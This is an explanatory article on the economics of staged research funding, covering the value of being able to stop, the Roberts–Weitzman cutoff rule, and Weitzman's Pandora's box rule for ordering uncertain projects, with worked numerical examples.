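# Sequential research and development: when each completed stage reveals whether to go on

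## What a staged project is and why the right to stop has value

Sequential research and development means paying for an uncertain project one part at a time and deciding, after each part, whether to pay for the next. A drug company runs a small trial before a large one. An oil company makes a seismic survey before it builds a rig, and a government that wants a new fuel industry may pay for one plant before it pays for twenty. The early work costs much less than the whole project and helps the funder judge whether the rest is worth paying for. Economists developed the theory of such projects around 1980, when American officials were arguing over how much public money to put into substitutes for imported oil, and have since applied it to nuclear power stations and start-up companies. Its central result is that a project that looks like a loss as a single purchase can still be worth starting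 if the funder is free to stop.

### The parts of the problem

Roberts and Weitzman (1981) introduced the standard model, the sequential development project, in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. The project passes through stages in a fixed order, such as building a prototype, then working intensively on one component, then on another. A stage is a part of the project that the funder pays for separately and that ends with new information and a choice to go on or stop. The money spent to complete a stage is a running cost. The payoff, or terminal benefit, comes only at the end, so a funder who stops early gets none of it. The payoff can be negative, for instance when a new technology proves worse than the one it was meant to replace.

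Running costs are sunk once the funder has paid them. No later decision can recover them, so they should have no bearing on what to do next. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal, but still to consider what the things already bought would be worth in another use. If finishing a project will cost 8 more and bring in 9, it is worth finishing, whether the funder has already spent 2 or 200.

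Nobody knows the terminal benefit in advance, so the funder uses its expected value, which is the sum of each possible benefit multiplied by its probability. An even chance of 18 or −2 has an expected value of 8. Deciding by expected value alone suits a government or a large firm with many projects better than it suits someone a single loss would ruin.

Variance measures how far the outcomes spread around the expected value. It is the average squared distance from that value, here 100, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 10. In a staged project, the variance represents what the funder has yet to learn. Each completed stage removes some of it and moves the estimate of the benefit up or down. The funder can't predict the direction before the stage begins, because any predictable change should already be in the estimate.

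Money that arrives later also counts for less, and discounting calculates how much less. At the 3.5 percent annual rate that *The Green Book* prescribed in February 2026, £1,000 due in five years counts as £842 today. The government has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent, as the University of York (2026) reported in November, which raises the figure to about £863.

The last tool is solving the problem backward, starting from the final decision, because whether stage 1 is worth paying for depends on what the funder will do after it. The funder works out the best final choice for every situation that might have arisen by then and puts a value on each situation. The funder then uses those values to make the previous decision.

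### "Build it all" or "take a further look"

After the oil embargo of 1973, American officials and legislators repeatedly discussed crash programmes to make synthetic fuel. They asked, roughly, whether the country should build an industry producing one or two million barrels a day by 1990. Nobody knew what the process would cost at that scale, what it would do to air and water, or how people in the rural West would react. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D Strategy for Synfuels*, thought officials should instead ask whether the prospects were good enough to justify "taking a further look". That could be sensible even if committing to build the industry was not.

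The first question leads to the all-or-nothing rule, under which the funder accepts a project only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected total cost. That rule is correct when the decision is irrevocable, but when the funder can stop partway, it omits the value of being able to do so. A small example shows how large that value is.

Suppose a funder is considering a two-stage project with an expected terminal benefit of 8, where all amounts are in millions of dollars. Stage 1 costs 2, and its result will move the estimated benefit up or down by 10 with equal probability. Stage 2 costs 8 and moves the estimate up or down by a further 4. A funder who finishes both stages receives the final benefit, even if it is negative. The two stages cost 10 in total for an expected benefit of 8, so the funder rejects the project under the all-or-nothing rule.

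We can value the project by working backwards from the result of stage 1. If the stage has gone well, the estimate is 18 and the remaining cost is 8, so going on is worth 10 on average. If it has gone badly, the estimate is −2 and going on would still cost 8, an expected loss of 10, so the funder stops and gets zero. Stage 1 therefore gives the funder an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5. Since the stage costs 2, the project the funder has just turned down is worth +3.

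| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Benefit if finished | Net result if the funder must finish | Net result if the funder stops after a bad stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up 10 | up 4 | 22 | +12 | +12 |
| up 10 | down 4 | 14 | +4 | +4 |
| down 10 | up 4 | 2 | −8 | −2 |
| down 10 | down 4 | −6 | −16 | −2 |
| **Average** | | **8** | **−2** | **+3** |

The right to stop is worth 5, the difference between the two averages, because it gives a one-half chance of avoiding an expected loss of 10. Delay reduces this value slightly. If stage 2 and the benefit are both five years away, discounting at 3 percent reduces the 10 to about 8.6, and the project is worth 2.3 today.

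Weitzman and colleagues give the condition in general form. Write B for the expected benefit, K₁ and K₂ for the costs of the two stages, and σ₁ for the size of the first shift, which is also its standard deviation since up and down are equally likely. A funder who will go on after good news and stop after bad news can expect

−K₁ + ½(B + σ₁ − K₂).

Setting this above zero and doubling both sides gives

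B + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂.

The cost of stage 1 counts twice because the funder pays it every time and goes on to collect only half the time. In the example the left side is 18 and the right side 12. Rearranging the terms makes the condition easier to read:

σ₁ − K₁ > (K₁ + K₂) − B.

The right side is the shortfall, the amount by which the project fails the all-or-nothing test (here 2). The left side is the size of the first shift minus the cost of finding out which way it goes (here 8). So a project that fails the all-or-nothing test can still be worth starting, but only if its first stage costs little relative to how much it reveals.

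The second shift, σ₂, does not appear in the condition because no decision follows stage 2, so nothing the funder learns from it can change what happens. If the two shifts were swapped, so that stage 1 moved the estimate by 4 and stage 2 by 10, the total variance would still be 116 (100 plus 16) and the total cost still 10. But the condition would become 12 > 12, and the project would be worth zero. Uncertainty adds value only if a stage removes it while there is still money left to save. Roberts and Weitzman extend this reasoning from two stages to a project under continuous review and derive an explicit funding rule for it.

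### Why a cancelled project need not have been a mistake

Half the time, the funder in the example spends 2, gets bad news and receives no return. Weitzman and colleagues say it is wrong to look only at cancelled projects, as an auditor might, and see each one as waste, because the possibility of stopping is what made the first stage worth paying for. The funder accepts a loss of 2 in the bad case for an average gain of 8 in the good one.

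This doesn't justify every cancelled project. If stage 1 had cost 6 instead of 2, the condition would have failed (18 against 20), and starting would have been a mistake even if the first result had come out well, because the decision to fund a first stage should be judged by what the funder knew when paying for it.

The value of being able to stop is clearer when the odds are long than when they are even. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, imagine a venture that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, and otherwise is worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, so as a single bet it loses $10 on average. Suppose an experiment has a one in ten chance of a good result, which would raise the chance of success to 10 percent. After a good result, the venture is worth $1,000 less the $110, or $890. A one in ten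 chance of $890 is worth $89, so any experiment that costs less than $89 is worth running, even though it will end the venture nine times in ten.

Venture capital works much like this. Kerr and colleagues found that among American start-ups that received their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009, about 55 percent ended at a loss for their investors, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the gross returns. Investors had difficulty predicting which companies would succeed. At one successful firm, the scores that partners gave each company at the time of the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual return. A high failure rate is therefore not proof of bad judgement, though it can result from it, because investors who stop too late also record many losses.

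Kerr and colleagues add that, in practice, an experiment has value only if someone can act on the result. Even an informative experiment has no value if nobody can document it, or if no investor will fund the next round when the good news arrives. The stigma of failure has the same effect as a higher cost of running the experiment, and it can deter founders from a test that has only a one-in-ten chance of going well.

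### Information that comes only from doing the work

So far the funder has had to pay for stage 1 to get the news. Some news comes anyway, and then the advice can reverse. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates the two cases. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material a project will take, and only work on the project can remove it. Market uncertainty concerns such things as prices and demand, and time removes it whether or not anyone is working. (Pindyck studies the part of it that affects construction costs, such as wages, the price of materials and changes in regulation.)

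Two small cases show the difference. In the first, a finished project pays $2.8. The first phase costs $1, after which the project is equally likely to be complete or to need another $4. The expected cost is $3, so the all-or-nothing rule gives an expected loss of $0.2. But a firm that pays the $1 and stops if a second phase is needed can expect −1 + ½(2.8) = $0.4. It should start, and it would learn nothing by waiting.

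In the second case, the project pays $3.2 and costs $3 today. Next period the cost is equally likely to fall to $2 or rise to $4, whatever the firm does. Investing now yields a sure $0.2. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, yields an expected ½(3.2 − 2) = $0.6, ignoring interest. The firm should therefore wait, even though the project passes the all-or-nothing test.

Waiting can also be better in the two-stage example. If the shift of 10 were to become public for free next year, the funder could wait and pay for both stages only if the news was good. Waiting would be worth ½(18 − 10) = 4, or about 3.9 discounted for a year at 3 percent, compared with 3 for starting at once.

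Which case applies is a question of fact. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that people too readily assume the first. Their subject is irreversible development, such as building on wild land. They accept that if information about the consequences comes only from developing, the case for some development grows stronger. Their example is exploratory drilling off the California coast, which is how a company finds out whether there is oil in commercial quantities. But in many of the disputes they had in mind, the main unknown was the environmental cost of going ahead, or the value of what would be lost. A research programme can often settle that without any development, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of local plants.

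Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to learn anything. The economist A. Myrick Freeman, whom they were answering, had assumed that even the smallest amount would reveal everything. If it takes a great deal, the first stage makes up most of the project and is no longer a cheap way to find out whether to continue.

### Two assumptions

Everything above assumes that the result of a small stage is a guide to the large one. Roberts and Weitzman mention wind-tunnel tests on small models, which remove much of the uncertainty about a new aircraft at little cost. The tests do this only to the extent that the full-size aircraft behaves like the model. Suppose that in the two-stage example the first result is right only 70 percent of the time. A good result should then raise the estimate by only 4, not 10, and the value of starting falls from 3 to zero. At 60 percent it is −1.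 A funder who wrongly treats the result as certain will still calculate +3, and the formula will not correct the error.

The other assumption is that running a stage does no harm beyond what it costs. Roberts and Weitzman set the value of stopping at zero in every situation, so a funder who quits loses only the money already spent. That is reasonable for a seismic survey. If a stage could injure people or release something that nobody can retrieve, the funder should add the expected harm to the running cost. That harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision, and cancelling the project afterwards does not undo it. In the example, a one-in-a-hundred chance that stage 1 does damage worth 300 is enough to offset the whole 3.

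## The Roberts–Weitzman rule for funding the next stage

The two-stage example contained only one decision that mattered, so we could value it by listing four outcomes. A project with fifty stages has too many outcomes to list, and in principle the best choice at each stage depends on the project's whole history. Roberts and Weitzman found a practical rule for funders that uses only the current estimate of the benefit, the uncertainty in that estimate and the expected cost of finishing. The rule is exact only if uncertainty falls in step with the remaining cost.

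### The model

At any point in the project, the funder expects to spend a further C to finish it. The funder's beliefs about the benefit from completing it follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As the work goes on, C and σ shrink, while μ rises or falls as the funder learns more.

The variance of the change in the estimate μ equals the reduction in σ². If σ falls from 20 to 10, σ² falls from 400 to 100, so the change in μ has a variance of 300, or a standard deviation of about 17. When σ is large, the estimate will therefore probably move a long way before the end.

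Roberts and Weitzman add two assumptions that make the problem solvable. First, σ stays proportional to C, so when half the expected cost remains, half the standard deviation remains too. Second, the funder reviews the project continuously, as though it had infinitely many tiny stages. The model has no interest rate, and the funder cares only about expected value.

Roberts and Weitzman make modest claims for their assumptions. They call the normal curve "perhaps the least objectionable" choice because the final benefit is roughly a sum of many independent contributions. They describe the fixed order of stages as a mathematical abstraction that leaves the funder a simple choice between stopping and going on. They defend proportionality partly by pointing out how little anyone knew about how uncertainty falls in real projects.

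### The rule

Under these assumptions, the funder should pay for the next stage if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right side is the average value of Y over only those cases in which Y is at least μ. It equals

σφ(μ/σ) / (1 − Φ(μ/σ)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Any spreadsheet will compute both.

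The right side rises with μ, so for a given C and σ the two sides are equal at exactly one μ. That value is the cutoff, the lowest expected terminal benefit at which the next stage is still worth funding.

Suppose finishing will cost an expected 10 and σ is 20. The cutoff is the μ at which φ(μ/σ)/(1 − Φ(μ/σ)) equals 10/20, or 0.5. This ratio is 0.5 when μ/σ is about −0.518, where φ is 0.349 and 1 − Φ is 0.698, so the cutoff is about −10.4. The funder should therefore pay for the next stage even if μ is −10, meaning the finished project is expected to do 10 worth of damage, and finishing it is expected to cost another 10. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the project would have an expected loss of 20.

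This is reasonable because the funder will finish the project only if the estimate improves. The estimate will typically still move by 20, and a little more spending will show whether it is rising. If it isn't, the funder quits.

The expected cost is 10 in every row of the table, and the uncertainty varies. The last column gives the value of a project with an expected benefit of 8, which would have an expected loss of 2 under the all-or-nothing rule.

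| σ | Cutoff | Value of the project when μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 12.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | −10.4 | 4.6 |
| 40 | −44.2 | 12.2 |

As σ goes to zero, the cutoff rises to 10 and the all-or-nothing rule returns, because there is nothing left to learn. The cutoff reaches zero when σ is about 1.25C, because at μ = 0 the right side of the rule is the average of the upper half of a bell curve, about 0.80σ, which then equals C. If σ is any larger, a funder who expects no benefit should still continue.

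The form of the rule is harder to explain than its behaviour. Because Y is centred at zero, not at μ, the right side is not the average benefit of a successful project. Roberts and Weitzman offer a geometric picture in which, weighted by the bell curve, the outcomes above C have the same total distance from C as those between the cutoff and C. But they concede that this doesn't really explain the rule, and that its justification is the proof.

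### Where the rule comes from

The proof treats the estimate μ as a diffusion, a path made up of countless tiny random moves. Let s = C be the expected cost still to come, and let r be the constant ratio σ/C. While the funder spends a small amount ds, the estimate makes a random move with mean zero and variance 2r²s ds. Adding up these variances from s down to zero gives r²s² = σ², as required.

Now let V(μ, s) be the value of the project to a funder who will make the best choice at every later point. As long as going on is worthwhile, V must equal its own expected value a moment later, minus the ds spent in between. In the limit this gives the equation

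r²s · ∂²V/∂μ² − ∂V/∂s − 1 = 0.

The equation holds only in the region where the funder continues, and the boundary of that region is not known beforehand. Mathematicians call this a free-boundary problem because they must solve for the boundary as well as V.

V and its slope with respect to μ are both zero at the boundary, and these two conditions determine where it lies. V is zero because the funder is about to quit. The slope is zero for a reason that also explains why continuous review makes a funder patient. If the slope were positive, a funder at the boundary could pay ds for one more tiny step, keep the gain if the news was good and quit if it was bad. The expected gain would be proportional to the square root of ds, which is far larger than ds when ds is very small (the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01). The step would therefore be worth taking, and the boundary would be in the wrong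 place.

The last property needed is homogeneity. If the funder keeps accounts in cents instead of dollars, μ, C, σ and V all grow by a factor of 100, but the right decision stays the same. For a given r, the decision can therefore depend only on the ratio of μ to C. The cutoff must be a fixed multiple of C, which is a straight line on a graph of the estimate against the remaining cost. This reduces an equation in two variables to an equation in one, which Roberts and Weitzman solve to get the rule.

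The direction of that line determines whether a project needs good news to continue. When σ is twice C, the multiple is −1.04, so the cutoff rises from −10.4 to −5.2 as the remaining cost falls from 10 to 5. An estimate that stays at −5 passes at the start but fails once the remaining cost drops below about 4.8, so the project needs good news before then. When σ is half of C, the multiple is +0.79, and the cutoff falls from 7.9 to 3.9 by the halfway point. A project whose estimate stays at 8 can then continue without good news.

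### What review is worth

The same solution gives the value of the project. Writing μ* for the cutoff,

V = μ − C + E[max(Y − μ, 0)] / P(Y ≥ μ*).

The part μ − C is what the funder would get by committing to finish. The rest is the value to the funder of being able to use what it learns from the work.

If a project has an expected benefit of zero, with C = 10 and σ = 20 as before, committing to finish it would lose 10. The numerator of the last term, 8.0, is the value of being able to discard a bad result at the end, after paying all the costs. That alone would reduce the loss to 2. Dividing the 8.0 by P(Y ≥ μ*), which is 0.698, gives 11.4, and the extra 3.5 comes from being able to quit partway through and save running costs. The project is therefore worth 11.4 − 10 = 1.4.

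The funder will probably never finish a project whose expected benefit is zero. The chance of completion is 1 − P(Y ≥ μ)/P(Y ≥ μ*), which is about 28 percent in this case. At an expected benefit of −5, the chance is 14 percent and the project is still worth 0.4. The chance of completion is also the slope of V, because the funder collects the benefit only on finishing. At an expected benefit of zero, an extra dollar of expected benefit therefore adds 28 cents to the project's value. Review adds little to a very promising project, and at an expected benefit of 20 the information term is down to 2.4.

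Roberts and Weitzman point out that if σ is large relative to C and the estimate is near the cutoff, the funder would gain from a more "roundabout" project, with higher costs and proportionally higher uncertainty. The project in the table with σ = 20 and an expected benefit of 8 is worth 4.6. If we double its expected cost to 20 and its σ to 40, it is worth 5.6, although committing to it would lose 12 instead of 2. This follows from the assumptions, but it also shows how the rule could be abused. A sponsor who wants money can lower the cutoff by exaggerating σ, which is harder to audit than an expected cost.

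### Uncertain running costs

Only the expected cost C enters the rule, so uncertainty about costs doesn't affect the cutoff. A project whose remaining stages will cost exactly 10 has the same cutoff as one whose remaining stages might cost anything from 2 to 30, with an average of 10. Uncertainty about the benefit does lower the cutoff.

The asymmetry arises because the model assumes that nothing in one stage helps the funder predict the cost of later stages. If a stage that should have cost 2 costs 6, the extra 4 is sunk and the remaining stages look exactly as expensive as before, so the funder has no reason to change the decision. News about the benefit can change the decision because it carries forward in μ. Roberts and Weitzman note one exception within their model, which is that funders whose tolerance for risk depends on wealth may choose differently after an expensive stage because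 they are now poorer.

In many projects, though, an overrun also helps predict later costs. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies of military research, including a dozen programmes to build airborne radar. Most of the radars used principles that engineers had understood since the end of the Second World War. Even so, in all but two of the programmes, spending after the first full-scale test was several times the spending before it. A funder who saw a bad test had learned a good deal about the remaining cost.

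Pindyck addresses this by fixing the payoff and letting the expected remaining cost change unpredictably as the work proceeds. The firm continues as long as that cost is below a critical number, which technical uncertainty raises. In *Optimal Project Management*, Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) assume that the benefit of completion is known but progress can slip backwards, so the effort needed to finish is uncertain. The best policy is again a cutoff rule, under which the funder abandons the project once it falls far enough from completion. They also find that the cutoff is stricter when the funder cannot see how hard the people doing the work are trying, since buying effort then costs more. The irrelevance of cost uncertainty is therefore a special result that holds when cost surprises are pure bad luck. A funder who sees the same component overrun three times should doubt that the overruns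 are just bad luck.

### How fast does uncertainty fall?

The assumption that σ is proportional to C was a compromise in an older dispute. Klein argued that early work is cheap and reveals a great deal. Developing a jet engine could cost more than $150 million, but testing a preliminary model cost $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study. Once a third to a half of the money had been spent, it was usually fairly clear which engines would turn out well. Across 71 cost estimates for 22 aircraft and missile systems, the errors shrank at a roughly steady rate over the development period. Because spending is lowest early in that period, Klein inferred that early dollars reduced the errors more than later ones, though some of the programmes lacked the spending data needed to check this.

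The economist Frederic Scherer, in a comment printed with Klein's paper, objected that a project has many unknowns, which are resolved at different times. In data that Scherer's group at Harvard collected, doubts about whether a weapon would work at all did fall sharply early on. Forecasts of development time and cost improved steadily, but reliability, operating cost and military usefulness mostly stayed uncertain until late.

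Scherer's point matters when applying the rule because σ has to describe uncertainty about the whole terminal benefit. If the main doubt is whether anyone will want the product, a successful early test may settle the engineering but barely change σ.

To allow for both patterns, Roberts and Weitzman replace proportionality with σ = kC^γ, where k and γ are positive constants and γ = 1 is the original case. If γ is above 1, uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, as Klein thought. Suppose γ = 2 and k is chosen so that σ is 10 when C is 10. Then σ is 40 when the remaining cost is 20, and 2.5 when it is 5. Early in such a project, a little money removes a lot of uncertainty, so the cutoff is well below C. Near the end the cutoff approaches C, and the funder returns to the all-or-nothing rule.

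If γ is below 1, the pattern reverses. With γ = ½ and the same starting point, σ is 20 when the remaining cost is 40, and 5 when it is 2.5. The funder should be almost as strict as under the all-or-nothing rule when the project is far from completion, because much must be spent before the informative work begins, and lenient relative to the remaining cost when the project is close to completion. Roberts and Weitzman found no explicit formula for the cutoff when γ differs from 1, but they proved how it behaves at the two extremes and computed the curves for γ = ½ and γ = 2.

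### Informative stages first

If all the stages are alike and independent, their variances add up, so a project with four stages left has four times the remaining cost of a project with one stage left but only twice the standard deviation, which gives γ = ½. A lower γ would mean that the stages with the most variance per dollar come last, and a funder who could choose the order would never arrange them that way. Roberts and Weitzman conclude that ½ is a natural lower bound on γ when the funder can choose the order, and that the funder should begin with the stages that give the most information per unit of expected cost.

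In the earlier two-stage example, the first stage removes 50 units of variance per unit of cost and the second only 2, and in that order the project was worth 3. If the funder starts with the expensive stage instead, the estimate becomes 12 or 4. Finishing costs only 2 more, so the funder goes on in both cases and the right to stop between the stages is worthless. The project is then not worth starting, whether or not the funder has to accept the final benefit. If the funder must accept it, as in the earlier example, the project is again worth −2. If the funder may discard a negative benefit, as in the 1981 model, the project is worth −0.5, since an estimate of 4 can still end at −6.

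By the formula above, a project with the same expected benefit of 8, cost of 10 and overall σ of 10.8 would be worth 1.4 if its uncertainty fell in proportion to cost. Two stages in the right order do better than continuous review of evenly spread information.

Some stages have to stay where they are. For example, nobody can test a component's reliability before someone has built it. The argument also covers only stages whose results are independent. Still, developers often have more freedom than a project plan suggests. Klein compared a developer to a detective whose job is to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply, and noted that developers who are keen to learn usually find ways to break the learning into smaller pieces.

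### When the stages are optional

So far, the funder has had to complete every stage to collect the benefit. But some research only provides information, so the funder can proceed without it. For example, a firm can launch a product without another consumer survey, and an oil company can drill without a seismic test. Roberts and Weitzman call such research a two-sided project, because the funder can end it either by going ahead at once or by dropping the idea.

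There are now two cutoffs, and they are symmetric around zero. For C = 10 and σ = 20, where C is the cost of doing all the optional research, they are about +16.1 and −16.1. Above 16.1 the funder should build now, below −16.1 the funder should give up, and in between it pays to keep studying. The lower cutoff is well below the −10.4 of the one-sided project, because good news can now end the spending early. In general the cutoffs are ±bσ, where b solves

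2Φ(b) − 1 = (σ/C)φ(b).

The symmetry is easiest to see in a choice between two designs. In Roberts and Weitzman's example, a planner must build either a coal or a nuclear power station. Let μ be the difference in expected benefit between them. Swapping the designs' labels only changes the sign of μ, so the cutoffs must be symmetric around zero. When the designs look equally good, the planner should seek more information however much research costs.

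That last conclusion is less striking than it sounds, because with C = 10 and σ = 1, further study is worthwhile only within 0.05 of zero. It holds because continuous review lets the planner buy an arbitrarily small amount of information. If even the smallest useful study has a significant cost, the planner may do better to toss a coin than to study further.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, study a similar problem in individual choice. A person chooses between two items without knowing how much better one is than the other, and incurs a constant cost for each moment of thought. The stopping boundaries are again symmetric and approach zero roughly in proportion to one over the time spent. Someone who has thought for a long time and still can't tell which option is better should conclude that they are nearly equal and pick one.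 But Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the cost of thinking may vary freely over time, any stopping boundary is optimal under some pattern of costs. An outsider who sees only when a person stopped therefore can't tell whether stopping was rational without independent knowledge of the costs.

Firms may also need to arrange access to optional stages in advance. Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Search with Planning*, object that the 1981 model lets a funder enter the next stage just by paying its running cost, whereas real firms must first reserve equipment, obtain permits or assemble a team. In their oil example, each of three stages costs 10 and has an even chance of a find worth 100, and the firm keeps its best find. After two stages, a firm that has already paid for access to the third should stop if its best find is worth at least 80. A firm that must pay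 a further 10 for access should stop if its best find is worth at least 60.

This is consistent with the principle about sunk costs, because the earlier payment matters only by making the remaining stages cheaper. In the 1981 rule, it would appear as a lower C. The older model leaves out the earlier decision about how much access to buy. In the example, the best plan is to pay for one stage at the outset and extend only after bad luck. That plan is worth 52.5, compared with 25 for booking all three stages.

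### Breakthroughs and setbacks

Roberts and Weitzman show that the normal curve follows from two conditions, rather than simply assuming it. The funder must know in advance how much uncertainty will remain at each later stage, and a small amount of work must change beliefs by only a small amount. In a 1979 version for the US Department of Energy, they give an elementary argument. If large moves become negligible as the steps get smaller, the distribution of possible estimates obeys the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar, whose solution is a bell curve.

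The rule doesn't cover projects that violate these conditions. A test that might be either decisive or inconclusive violates the first, because nobody can say beforehand how much doubt it will remove. A discovery or a disaster violates the second. Roberts and Weitzman suggest the name "Eureka" project for work that can lead to a sudden breakthrough, and say that analyzing mixed cases is well beyond the scope of their paper.

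A change to the two-stage example shows why the mean and variance are then no longer enough. Suppose that stage 1, instead of moving the estimate by 10 either way, raises it by 30 one time in ten and otherwise lowers it by 3⅓. The average move is still zero and the variance is still 100, but the funder goes on only after the breakthrough, and the project is worth 1 instead of 3. If the signs are reversed, so that stage 1 lowers the estimate by 30 one time in ten and otherwise raises it by 3⅓, the value is again 1, but the funder goes on nine times in ten. The two projects have the same μ, σ and C, yet the first will probably be stopped after stage 1 and the second will probably continue. A funder who put the variance into a formula built for gradual news would overvalue both.

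When news comes suddenly, its absence is also informative. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention (2018)*, a decision-maker waiting for a breakthrough acts either when it arrives or when its continued absence has shifted beliefs far enough the other way. *Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference (2018)* shows that, among comparable ways of learning, waiting for decisive evidence that arrives at random moments gives the widest spread of decision dates, which makes planning harder for a funder with an annual budget.

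Bonatti and colleagues extend their model to include breakdowns, which end a project at once. The person running the project can choose a faster method that makes a breakdown more likely. The funder should allow the faster method while the project is far from completion. Under some further assumptions, once the project passes a certain point, the funder should insist on the safe method and penalise breakdowns, because a nearly finished project is worth protecting. This reasoning depends on a breakdown destroying only the project itself, which is worth little at the start.

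## Pandora's box: which uncertain project to investigate first

The Roberts–Weitzman rule applies to a single project that yields nothing if the funder stops. Often, though, there are several ways to reach the same goal, such as rival processes for making a chemical, and the funder will use only the best of them. The funder must then decide where to start as well as when to stop. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved this problem for single-stage projects. The solution gives each project a number that depends only on that project, and the funder starts with the project that has the highest number.

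### The problem and the rule

Weitzman imagines a searcher, Pandora, with several closed boxes. Each contains a reward that she can't see, but she knows its probability distribution. The rewards are independent, so she learns nothing about one box by opening another. She pays a fee to open a box and learns what is inside only after a delay. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and may stop whenever she likes. When she stops, she keeps the largest reward she has found, or a fallback that she had from the start. She wants to maximize the expected present value of what she keeps, minus the fees.

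In research, each box is a technology that might do the same job more cheaply. The fee is the running cost of developing it, and the reward is the saving. The fallback is to keep the current technology, which saves nothing.

Pandora could in principle solve the problem backward, but she would have to value every combination of closed boxes together with every possible best reward so far. Twenty boxes already have more than a million combinations. Weitzman showed that she can skip all this by calculating one reservation price for each box, which is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She then follows two rules:

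- **Selection:** if she opens a box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation price.
- **Stopping:** she should stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

To find a box's reservation price, suppose Pandora has a sure reward z and only this box left. If she leaves it closed, she gets z. If she opens it, she pays the fee c, waits, and takes the larger of z and the box's reward x. Let F be the distribution of x, and let β be the discount factor for the delay, so that a dollar at the end of it counts as β dollars now. Opening the box is worth

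−c + β[z + ∫(x − z)dF(x)],

where the integral covers only rewards above z. Pandora is sure of z whatever the box contains, and the integral is the average amount by which the box improves on it. The reservation price is the z at which opening the box is worth exactly z. Setting the expression equal to z and rearranging gives

c = β∫(x − z)dF(x) − (1 − β)z.

The right side is the discounted expected improvement minus the cost of waiting for z. Only one value of z satisfies the equation, and a higher fee, a longer delay or a higher interest rate lowers it. With no delay, β is 1 and the fee equals the expected improvement.

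### Alpha and omega

In Weitzman's example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two candidate technologies, alpha and omega. It will use at most one of them. The interest rate is 10 percent per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
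| Expected saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Value as the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Omega should go first because it has the higher reservation price, even though alpha costs less, takes less time, has a higher expected saving and a better worst case, and is less risky. Weitzman guessed that most economists or engineers would develop alpha first.

Solving the equation for z gives each project's reservation price. For alpha, β is 1/1.1 and only the saving of 100 is above z, so 15 = 0.909 × 0.5(100 − z) − 0.091z, and z = 55.8. For omega, β is 1/1.21, so 20 = 0.826 × 0.2(240 − z) − 0.174z, and z = 58.0.

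Comparing the two plans' expected values confirms that the department should start with omega. If it starts with alpha and alpha saves 100, it should stop, because developing omega as well would reduce the expected value to 85.8. If alpha saves only 55, it should go on to develop omega, which raises the expected value slightly, to 56.0. Overall, starting with alpha is worth 55.9. Starting with omega, then developing alpha only if omega fails, is worth 56.3.

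The reason is easier to see without interest. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) works through this version, in which the reservation prices are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. Starting with omega is worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. A department that started with alpha would always develop both, because omega would be worth trying even after alpha produced a saving of 100. Starting with omega leads to the same technology in use, but avoids alpha's cost of 15 in the one case in five where omega succeeds. That saves 3 on average, which is the difference between the two plans.

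Alpha is still the more valuable project, in that the department would lose more without it. The reservation price determines only the order of investigation. If the budget covers just one project, the department should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 alone against omega's 19.7. Weitzman warns that the rule can fail whenever the searcher can open only some of the boxes. An agency with money for ten projects out of fifty therefore can't just take the ten with the highest reservation prices. It would first have to work out which ten to keep, a much harder calculation, and then apply the rule to them.

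### Why only good outcomes affect the order

Suppose alpha's worse outcome were a saving of 0 instead of 55. Without interest, its reservation price would still be 70, because the integral includes only rewards above z. The best plan would be worth 56 instead of 78, but the order would be the same. Pandora can open a box at any time, so the only reason to open it now is the chance that it will end the search. If the result is too poor to end the search, she goes on to the next box, and how poor it was doesn't affect which box she should have opened first.

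For the same reason, spreading a box's possible rewards further apart without changing their average can raise its reservation price but never lower it. Weitzman concludes that projects with a low probability of a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation." Pandora favours such projects even though she cares only about expected value and has no taste for risk, because she can discard a bad reward. A searcher who disliked risk would lean towards safer boxes.

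The formula is simplest when a project either succeeds, with probability p and reward R, or yields nothing. With no delay, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), so

z = R − c/p.

The term c/p is the average spending per success. If every project would yield the same R, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar, p/c. This is also a standard rule for looking for a lost object. Suppose a new process would be worth 100. One route to it costs 20 and has a 50 percent chance of working, while another costs 3 and has a 10 percent chance. Their reservation prices are 60 and 70, so the searcher should try the second route first. That order has an expected value of 34, compared with 33.5 for the reverse.

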